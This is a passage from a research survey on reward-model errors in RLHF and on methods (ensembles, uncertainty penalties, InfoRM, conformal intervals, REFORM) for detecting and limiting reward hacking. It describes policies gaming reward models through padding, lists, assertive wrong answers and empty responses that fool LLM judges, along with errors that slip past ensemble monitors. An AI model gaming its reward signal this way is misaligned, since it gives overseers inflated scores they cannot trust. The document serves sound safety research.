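The human ranking used to check the scores came from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 people had made about 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.29 between a reward model and the website, and 0.55 between two reward models. If there are no ties, this means that a reward model and the website put about 65% of pairs in the same order, and two reward models about 78%. Out of more than 7,000 items, the website's users ranked "Black people" around 203rd,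 while the models ranked it 6,591st on average.

A disagreement with the website isn't necessarily an error, because its users are not a representative sample, they saw pictures, and they answered a slightly different question. The users ranked "Universe" first, while the models put it 320th on average, and neither position is clearly wrong. The low ranks for minority groups are better evidence of a fault because they fit the pattern in the one-word test.

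Longer answers are too numerous to score exhaustively, so the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly replaces tokens to raise the score. For one 2-billion-parameter model, the best one-word answer to the original question was "LOVE", which scored 4.6. The algorithm found a version with formatting marks around the word that scored 9.0. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the model predicts with 98.9% probability that people would prefer the version with the marks, which is hard to believe. This fits the usual meaning of a confident error, although nobody asked people to compare the two answers. The study had no other uncertainty signal for individual answers, so it is unclear whether an ensemble would have flagged this one.

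Many of the highest-scoring longer answers were ungrammatical. A policy trained to stay close to an ordinary language model would rarely write them. Christian and colleagues leave open how the biases they found would affect training.

### Judges that accept empty answers

Reasoning models often train on questions with known answers, and a language model may judge whether each response is correct. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that such judges can mark some responses with no real content as correct. It measures the rate of these false positives for a range of judges and datasets.

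An ordinary accuracy test can easily miss this weakness because the wrong answers in the test are usually real attempts at the problem. Suppose a judge grades 95% of real attempts correctly but accepts half of all empty responses. If one in 1,000 test responses were empty, the judge's measured accuracy would fall by less than 0.05 percentage points, but a policy that learned to give only empty responses would get full marks half the time.

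The study also trained judges, called Master-RMs, that resist these responses. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, was right on 95.2% of the examples in one public test set and 86.8% in another, ahead of GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. The judges therefore did not have to give up accuracy on ordinary answers to gain this resistance.

A false positive rate measures how often a judge accepts a wrong answer, not how confident it is when it does. The researchers also supplied the responses, so the rates don't show how often a policy in training would produce such responses.

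### Searches guided by the reward model

Testing a reward model with fixed changes to its inputs, such as typing errors, will miss faults peculiar to that model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, present REFORM, a method that uses the reward model's own scores to search for good responses that score too low and bad responses that score too high, then retrains the model on them.

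To find a good response with a low score, REFORM starts from a policy $\pi$ trained to give responses that people prefer. At each step it considers the five most probable next tokens and picks the token $t$ that minimises

$$r(x, y_{<i}, t) - \alpha \log \pi(t \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the response so far. The first term is the reward for the unfinished response, which stands in for the reward of the finished one. The second penalises improbable tokens so that the text stays readable. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\alpha$, which would favour improbable tokens and is evidently a slip.) To find a bad response with a high score, REFORM reverses the search. It starts from a policy trained on preferences with the labels swapped and picks tokens that raise the reward.

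The search chooses only among tokens from a suitable policy, which is meant to keep each response good or bad as intended. Two other language models, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4, checked whether the responses stayed that way. The search succeeds if a good variant scores below the pair's original bad response, or if a bad variant scores above the pair's original good response.

REFORM found more of the first kind of error than random changes or prompting a language model to vary chosen attributes. It did only about as well as those simpler methods at finding bad responses with high scores, which are the errors a policy would exploit. REFORM found more of these when it considered ten or more tokens at each step, but the text was less readable.

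The examples show that some errors are confident. In response to a request for help with stealing personal data, a misspelt and partly nonsensical answer scored 6.0, while the response that raters had preferred scored 3.4. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that margin corresponds to a 93% probability that the misspelt answer is preferred. Some other examples are less clearly failures. One "good" variant, a garbled refusal to suggest a harmless prank, may have deserved its low score. Pathmanathan and Huang evaluate the errors by their scores, without a separate signal such as ensemble disagreement.

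For retraining, they took the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, generated variants of both responses and added the failures with corrected labels. These are the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly by the largest margins, so the search began where the model was most confident. One of the datasets grew by 10%, from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. That is two new pairs for every selected one, the number that would result if every attempt had produced a failure.

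On average, adding extra words, capital letters, repetition or misspellings to responses lowered the models' accuracy less than before retraining, although capital letters were a slight exception. Accuracy on unchanged pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the differences amount to about three and nine pairs. Full retraining was necessary because training the existing reward model further on only the new pairs lowered accuracy on the second dataset to 51.5%, close to guessing.

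*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also trains reward models on adversarial examples, and it draws on earlier research that uses ensembles to estimate uncertainty. If a search of this kind selects responses by ensemble disagreement, it can find only errors that the ensemble already marks as uncertain. Suppose one reward model gives a response a score of 9 and another gives it a 2. A search for large differences would find the response, but so would an uncertainty penalty based on the same two models. If both models gave a bad response a 9, the search would miss it. Retraining on errors that cause disagreement could still improve a reward model, but finding them gives little evidence of how many errors the models share.

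### Errors that policies have reached

Researchers found nearly all of these errors by designing a response, a change of wording or a search. A policy in training searches differently, because it starts from ordinary responses and is usually penalized for moving away from them. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that if the original policy doesn't write strange text, a reward model that doesn't penalize such text won't lead training towards it. Their argument is strong when applied to best-of-n, but weaker for reinforcement learning, which can make rare responses common.

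Best-of-n sampling gives some evidence of how much the biases matter in practice. Fein and colleagues drew 64 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Removing the length bias raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. On open-ended requests, removing it improved length-adjusted results for four of the five reward models.

Wu and colleagues also drew 64 responses and compared the ones their two reward models ranked highest. Llama 3 70B, acting as judge, preferred the choices of the model trained with paraphrases in up to 59% of cases, and in 57% to 58% when only responses of nearly equal length were compared. This suggests that sensitivity to wording affects which responses rank highest. However, Llama 3 70B had also written the paraphrases used in training, so its preferences may have favoured the model trained on them.

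Pathmanathan and Huang used reinforcement learning to train policies against reward models with and without REFORM's corrections. Gemini rated the responses as slightly less harmful when the reward model had been corrected. Pathmanathan and Huang attribute this to the removal of misleading correlations, which would mean that the policy trained without the corrections had learned some of them. Training stopped early, so the comparison doesn't test what a longer search would find.

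The preference for assertive wording, which Leng and colleagues linked to overconfident chatbots, is the clearest case of a reward-model bias that also appears in trained policies. Fein and colleagues found the same preference in newer reward models but did not train policies against them. They note that the original policy and the training algorithm may also affect which biases a policy learns. It is unknown whether an uncertainty signal would have flagged the assertive wrong answers that these reward models favoured.

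## Whether ensembles and uncertainty penalties stop the exploitation

Researchers can only learn whether an uncertainty signal flags the errors that policies exploit by optimising policies against reward models that have one. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports the most direct test, which used ensembles of reward models. The ensembles produced better policies than single reward models did, but some exploits survived because every member made the same error.

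### Twenty-five reward models for each task

The team used T5, a family of language models from Google, in sizes of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. At each size they trained five models from scratch on the same collection of text. The five differed only in their random seed, a number that determined the initial weights and which part of the collection the model read. The team then turned each model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

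The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarising news articles without adding false claims. The reward models for the first two learned from human preferences, and those for the third learned from examples labelled for whether one text follows from another.

On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. To see whether they still agreed on optimised outputs, the team let one model choose the best of several summaries and had the others score its choice. These are the average scores for the largest models:

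| Summaries drawn | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.78 | 1.66 | 1.51 |
| 16 | 2.45 | 2.26 | 2.02 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 |

The model used to choose the summaries scored the improvement at 2.21 points. Models with different pretraining scored it at 1.68, about three quarters as much. The scores differ because the choosing model tended to select summaries it overrated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Models with the same pretraining as the choosing model shared about half of this overestimate. The gap was no smaller for large models than for small ones. The remaining 1.68 points may also include errors common to all 25 models, which this comparison can't detect.

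Shared pretraining can hide reward hacking from developers who use a second reward model as a check. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of their preference data. They used one to train a policy and the other to evaluate it, and found that the two models' scores diverged during training. Both reward models started from base models pretrained on the same data, so Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the gap between the scores understated the reward hacking.

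As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank the policy's summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the models had different pretraining. Disagreement within an ensemble therefore gives some warning that a policy has started producing outputs whose scores are unreliable.

### How much the ensembles helped

The team built ensembles of five reward models in two ways. The members of a *finetune ensemble* share one pretrained model and differ only in the seed for reward training. Each member of a *pretrain ensemble* was pretrained separately.

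They combined the five scores by taking the mean, the median, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation, which penalizes uncertainty. Suppose four members score a response 3 and the fifth scores it −2. The median is 3, the mean is 2, the mean minus the standard deviation is 0, and the minimum is −2. If all five score it 3, every method returns 3, whether or not the response deserves it.

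A larger T5 reward model then compared the chosen responses with those of the original policy. With the largest ensemble members, the chosen responses won this share of the comparisons:

| Task | One reward model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
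| Assistant answers, best of 32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% | 79.7% |

Pretrain ensembles did best, but penalizing disagreement among their members worked slightly worse than taking a plain average. Most of the benefit seems to come from averaging out the members' separate errors, and little from penalizing disagreement. The penalty did help the smallest models on Reddit summaries, where it raised the pretrain ensemble's win rate from 72.1% to 73.1%.

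Reinforcement learning was a harder test because it moved the policies much further. The next table gives the larger reward model's score for policies trained on Reddit summaries with the smallest reward models:

| Strength of KL penalty | One reward model | Finetune ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean | Pretrain ensemble, mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.40 | −0.39 | −0.37 | −0.33 |
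| 0.03 | −0.46 | −0.46 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| 0.01 | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 | −0.96 |

With the weakest KL penalty, every policy got worse. The pretrain ensemble reduced the decline but didn't prevent it, and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean score gave slightly worse results than using the mean alone. With larger reward models, of 770 million or 3 billion parameters, pretrain ensembles produced policies whose scores kept rising as the KL penalty weakened.

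These scores may be too high for all the policies, because the larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The team therefore also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on those data, to compare responses from the largest models, but did not have people judge them. The policies trained with ensembles also did better in these comparisons, but win rates fell as policies moved further from the original, which indicated more reward hacking than the scores had shown.

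### Errors that every member made

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared policies trained against a pretrain ensemble with policies trained against its individual members, to look for habits the policies had picked up in training.

On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50% for the policies trained with the ensemble and with three of its five members individually. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists, so the labels did not favour lists overall. On Reddit posts, the ensemble's policy came to write summaries twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled in length. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries with slightly more copying, and training greatly amplified both preferences.

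The policies trained to summarize news articles learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which are less likely to contradict the article. The team suspects that all the reward models led the policies to this simple strategy, which would explain why ensembles hardly helped on that task.

These figures describe what the policies wrote, not how much the members' scores differed on each response, and a longer summary can be a better one. But the paper also gives a real answer from the assistant task that every member scored above average, even though it was verbose and didn't address the request. Neither a low score nor disagreement flagged this error.

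A small calculation shows why shared errors are so awkward for an ensemble. Suppose each of $K$ members has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two members have a correlation of $\rho$. Then

$$\text{variance of the average's error} = \sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{K}\right), \qquad \text{expected variance between members} = \sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If a single member is typically wrong by $\sigma$, the average of five members with independent errors is typically wrong by $0.45\sigma$, while the members differ by about $\sigma$, so their disagreement overestimates the error of the average. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average is wrong by $0.92\sigma$ and the members differ by only $0.45\sigma$. At that correlation, adding members can't reduce the error below $0.89\sigma$. Optimising a policy for high scores with low disagreement also favours responses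 on which the members share their errors, so a correlation measured on ordinary responses may underestimate the correlation on optimised ones.

Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the failures to policy outputs that lie far from the training data. Ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The researchers expect Monte Carlo dropout to have the same weakness and recommend signals that measure how far a response lies from the preference data.

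Their five pretraining runs also used the same text. Reward models from different developers might share fewer errors, although Kim and colleagues found a good deal of overlap even between unrelated language models. Pretraining a large model five times would be very expensive, so the better kind of ensemble is impractical for most developers.

### Why an earlier test was more optimistic

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, arguing that ensembles effectively mitigate reward hacking. They tested two cautious ways of combining scores. Worst-case optimisation uses the lowest score in the ensemble, and uncertainty-weighted optimisation lowers the mean when the members disagree.

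The most important difference is probably the source of the labels. Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues before them, used synthetic labels, which came from a single reward model instead of people. That model's scores define quality, so if it scores long answers higher, an ensemble that learns to do the same has made no error. Human raters can reward length for bad reasons, and every member of an ensemble learns from the same ratings. Synthetic labels remove this source of shared error.

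The two studies also trained their policies differently. Coste and colleagues recorded score and KL divergence during training. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy roughly to convergence at each of several KL penalties. They point out that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest score available at that divergence, so its exploits may be incomplete.

The kind of ensemble also differed between the studies, but that can't explain the less encouraging result. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles with separate pretraining as well as the usual kind, and separate pretraining reduced reward hacking. Both studies found that ensembles help, but they differ on how much exploitation remains. On that question, the test with human labels is closer to actual practice.

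### Caution about unfamiliar responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* replaces ensemble disagreement with a measure of how unfamiliar a response is. It adapts a technique from exploration research, where an agent earns a bonus for visiting situations it predicts badly, by turning the prediction error into a penalty.

The method takes the features $T(x, y)$ that a frozen reward model computes at one of its layers, and trains a small second network $P(x, y)$ to reproduce them on ordinary responses from the policy. This network should do well on the kinds of response it has seen and badly on others. Best-of-n then selects the response with the highest value of

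$$r(x, y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x, y) - T(x, y)\rVert^2.$$

Training the second network needs prompts but no human labels.

The tests used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and three sets of reasoning problems. A response counted as good only if its answer was correct, so this measure of quality didn't depend on any reward model. The second network learned only from responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which made the other two sets a test on unfamiliar material. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of draws, followed by the accuracy at 512 draws:

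| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward and caution | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Caution alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two sets, the best results came from ignoring the reward and choosing the most predictable response. The reward model must have been very unreliable there, so part of the improvement comes from reducing its influence. That would help regardless of how well the penalty identified the reward model's errors.

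At the same penalty strength and 512 draws, accuracy on GSM8K was 81.0% when the second network learned to reproduce the reward model's features, as in caution, and 74.9% when it learned to reproduce a random network's features.

The paper also analyzes a simplified case with linear rewards. Under conditions it describes as fairly strong, it proves that the advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$ and that the shortfall from the best available response becomes negligible relative to that response's reward.

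The penalty lowers the scores of responses that are unusual for the reward model. A wrong solution in an ordinary style should have a small prediction error and keep its score, while a correct but unusual solution may lose points. Best-of-n also doesn't update the policy, so these experiments don't test whether reinforcement learning against the penalised score could teach it to write responses that score highly and are easy to predict.

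### Penalising outlying features

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, did use a distance penalty in reinforcement learning. They first changed how the reward model learns its features. Their model, InfoRM, compresses each response $X$ into features $S$ and maximises

$$I(S; Y) - \beta\, I(X; S \mid Y),$$

where $Y$ is the human preference and $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards features that help predict the preference. The second charges for whatever else the features retain, which should make the reward model less likely to use irrelevant details.

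They then measured how far each new response lies from those of the original policy. If the original responses have average features $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the policy maximises

$$r(x, y) - \gamma\sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)},$$

where $s$ holds the features of the new response and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root is the Mahalanobis distance, here from a single average. It has much the same form as the uncertainty of *RewardUQ*'s Bayesian linear head, but $\Sigma$ comes from the original policy's responses instead of the differences within preference pairs. The penalty therefore measures how much the policy has changed in feature space, not how much the reward model knows about a response.

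The team trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4 compare the results. For the policy based on Llama 2, the full method won and lost these shares of comparisons, with the rest tied:

| Opponent | Helpfulness prompts, won / lost | Harmlessness prompts, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 59.8% / 10.9% | 65.8% / 6.4% |
| Ordinary reward model with KL penalty | 66.3% / 9.6% | 42.8% / 16.1% |
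| Ensemble, mean | 50.9% / 13.6% | 57.2% / 10.5% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 45.5% / 16.7% | 51.3% / 14.9% |
| Ensemble, uncertainty-weighted | 50.3% / 15.9% | 56.5% / 10.8% |
| InfoRM without the distance penalty | 28.2% / 24.2% | 39.2% / 16.3% |

The full method beat all three ensembles, but the distance penalty added little on helpfulness prompts (last row), where most of the gain came from the new reward model, InfoRM. The penalty helped more on harmlessness prompts, where InfoRM alone still led to some reward hacking. Its benefit there shrank when training used twice as many helpfulness prompts as harmlessness prompts, which made hacking less common.

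GPT-4 is separate from the reward models, so its verdicts are some evidence of real improvement, though it may share biases with them. The InfoRM paper also used GPT-4 to label known types of exploit, such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. The labelled responses lay far from the original responses in InfoRM's feature space, but this is not evidence about exploits that GPT-4's instructions didn't describe.

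Responses that were outliers in an ordinary reward model's features were not reliably exploits. The contrast with InfoRM is a little surprising, because Yang and colleagues found that a similar kind of compression can hide unfamiliar inputs. The two results are compatible if the exploits were extreme in features that InfoRM kept. For instance, refusing too readily is an excess of something raters often reward. An exploit that differs from good responses only in details that InfoRM discards would have ordinary features, so it would not be penalized.

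Miao and colleagues also used the distance to monitor training. If the original responses' features follow a Gaussian distribution, a standard statistical test flags about 1% of them as outliers. They tracked the share of the trained policy's responses that the same test flags. With ordinary reward models, this share stayed low early in training and rose sharply later, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop. The share is less useful as evidence that the penalty works, because the penalty directly reduces the distance on which the test is based.

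### Reward intervals with a coverage guarantee

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to give each reward an interval with a mathematical guarantee. Their reward model predicts several quantiles for a response's rating. For example, the rating should fall below the 0.1 quantile one time in ten. The median serves as the reward, and the distance between a low and a high quantile measures the model's uncertainty.

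The guarantee comes from *conformal prediction*, which tests the intervals on held-out cases and widens or narrows them accordingly. Suppose a developer has 999 rated responses that the model didn't train on and wants intervals that contain the rating 90% of the time. For each response, she finds how many of the bands between neighbouring quantiles the interval must span to include the rating. She sorts these 999 numbers and uses the 900th smallest for every new response. If a new response comes from the same source, its own number is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has at least a 90% chance of being covered. In general,

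$$\Pr\bigl[R \in \mathcal{I}(X)\bigr] \ge 1 - \alpha,$$

where $R$ is the rating, $\mathcal{I}(X)$ the interval and $\alpha$ the permitted failure rate. The quantiles can be poor and the guarantee still holds, although the intervals will then be wide.

The proof requires the new case and the calibration cases to be *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Policy training breaks this condition because it changes the source of the responses to raise their scores. Even best-of-n can badly weaken the guarantee. If the intervals fail for 10% of the policy's ordinary responses, and those responses get the highest scores, best-of-10 picks one of them about 65% of the time. Reinforcement learning can produce responses that were almost absent from the calibration set, and the guarantee doesn't cover those.

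The intervals have two further limits, even without policy training. The 90% is an average, so the failures may all fall on one kind of response, like the errors on Welsh pages. Pan and colleagues also prove that coverage approaches 90% for nearly every individual response, but only if the learned quantiles approach the true ones, which is unlikely for responses that exploit the model. The second limit is that the intervals cover the rating a response would receive, so if raters systematically overrate flattery, a valid interval will contain the inflated rating.

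The second half of the method uses the intervals in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that draws a group of responses to each prompt. GRPO gives each response an *advantage*, the number of standard deviations by which its score exceeds the group's average, and makes responses with positive advantages more likely. The new version is

$$\tilde{A}_i = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + u_i^2}\cdot\frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma_s},$$

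where $r_i$ is the score, $\mu$ the group's average and $u_i$ an uncertainty proportional to the width of the interval. The signal variance $\sigma_s^2$ is the group's variance minus the average of $u_i^2$. The first factor is the one in Smith and Winkler's correction, and it shrinks the advantage of uncertain responses.

In an example from the paper, a group of four includes a concise, useful response that scores 8 and a padded one that scores 20, with a group average of 9. Ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of −0.15 and +1.66, so it discourages the good response and encourages the bad one. If the uncertainty is 10 for the padded response and 1 for the others, the new formula cuts the padded response's advantage to about 0.40, but the good response's falls to −0.22 because the padded response still raises the average. The weighting can shrink an advantage but never change its sign. If the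 padded response had a narrow interval instead, it would keep nearly its full advantage, like the unflagged error among the three hypothetical responses earlier.

The experiments tested only how well the reward model predicted ratings in three existing datasets. Pan and colleagues measured the prediction error on the half of the responses with the lowest uncertainty. On HelpSteer, a collection of responses rated for helpfulness, the average error was 0.423 points, compared with 0.509 for an ensemble and 0.595 for a random half. The method had the lowest error on all three datasets, so its intervals help identify reliable predictions on familiar data.

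An average over half the responses can still hide a few large errors, which are the ones that policy training would exploit. The abstract claims that the method reduces reward hacking, but the experiments include no trained policy, and the paper leaves online training and severe distribution shift to future work.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. An agent scores each action $a$ in state $s$ by

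$$J(s, a) = \frac{\mu(s, a)}{1 + \lambda\bigl(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s, a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s, a)\bigr)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value an ensemble predicts for the action, $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement within the ensemble, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among annotators. The other symbols are fixed weights.

The main test used small grids in which an agent was meant to walk to a goal worth 10 points. Some squares were traps that appeared to be worth 4 points but were harmful under a hidden true reward. On the largest grid, an ordinary agent visited traps about 4,290 times in its last 100 episodes, while an agent using the new method visited them 274 times, or 93.6% less often. The hidden reward provides an independent measure of quality, but it is available only because the experimenter designed the whole world.

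Singha also built the warning into the experiment by making one of the three simulated annotators much noisier at the traps, with a standard deviation of 1.0 there and 0.2 elsewhere, so annotator disagreement pointed to the traps from the start. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because on the smallest grid ensemble disagreement alone still cut visits from about 16 to 4, while annotator disagreement alone cut them to 9. With both signals, visits fell to almost zero.

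Agents can also avoid traps without completing the task. On the smallest grid, the method's average true return was −4.0, which is what an agent would get by taking all 40 permitted steps, with a penalty of 0.1 per step, and reaching nothing. But the paper reports an observed return of 9.1 for the same agents, which would fit reaching the goal. It also gives the gap between the two returns as 3.2, although the averages differ by 13.1. These figures leave it unclear how well the agents performed.

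The method would need changes to work on a language reward model's scores, because those scores have no fixed zero. Suppose an uncertain response scores 4 and a certain one 3, and the formula divides the first score by 2 and the second by 1. The certain response wins by 3 to 2. Subtracting 10 from both original scores does not change the preferences they predict, but the discounted scores become −3 for the uncertain response and −7 for the certain one, so the uncertain response now wins. Subtracting an uncertainty penalty from each score, instead of dividing, avoids this problem.

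Singha also tested simulated walking robots, where ordinary agents earned returns of about 350 and agents trained with the new method stayed near 110. The paper treats 110 as the return of a stable walk, based on a separate policy trained with a penalty for jerky movement. Higher returns could come from exploiting the simulator or from walking faster, so this comparison is less informative than the grid experiments. None of the experiments involved a language model.

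### When distance and disagreement diverge

Caution and InfoRM's penalty both assume that unfamiliar responses are the dangerous ones. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) describes an exception in which a policy's outputs lay closer to the reward model's training data while disagreement within an ensemble rose. A penalty based on distance would have shrunk in this case, while one based on ensemble disagreement would have grown. The study covers only a few settings, so it shows that the two signals can move in opposite directions but not how often they do.

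Members of an ensemble can disagree about a response that is close to the training data, because the similar responses in the data may not settle which one is better. A reward model can be trained on thousands of polite, well-organised answers without learning to tell a sound argument from an unsound one. A policy that moves towards such answers gets closer to the data, but the ensemble members may still rank its arguments differently.

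Using both signals would catch errors that only one of them flags, but it would still miss a response that is both familiar and agreed on. The lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found may be an example. About 8% of the answers in their preference data were already lists, so a new list need not look unusual, and policies trained against most of the ensemble's members learned to write them. Training changed how often the policies wrote lists, which a signal computed for one response at a time can't show. A developer could detect the change by comparing a large batch of a policy's answers with the preference data, but only if she thought to count lists.
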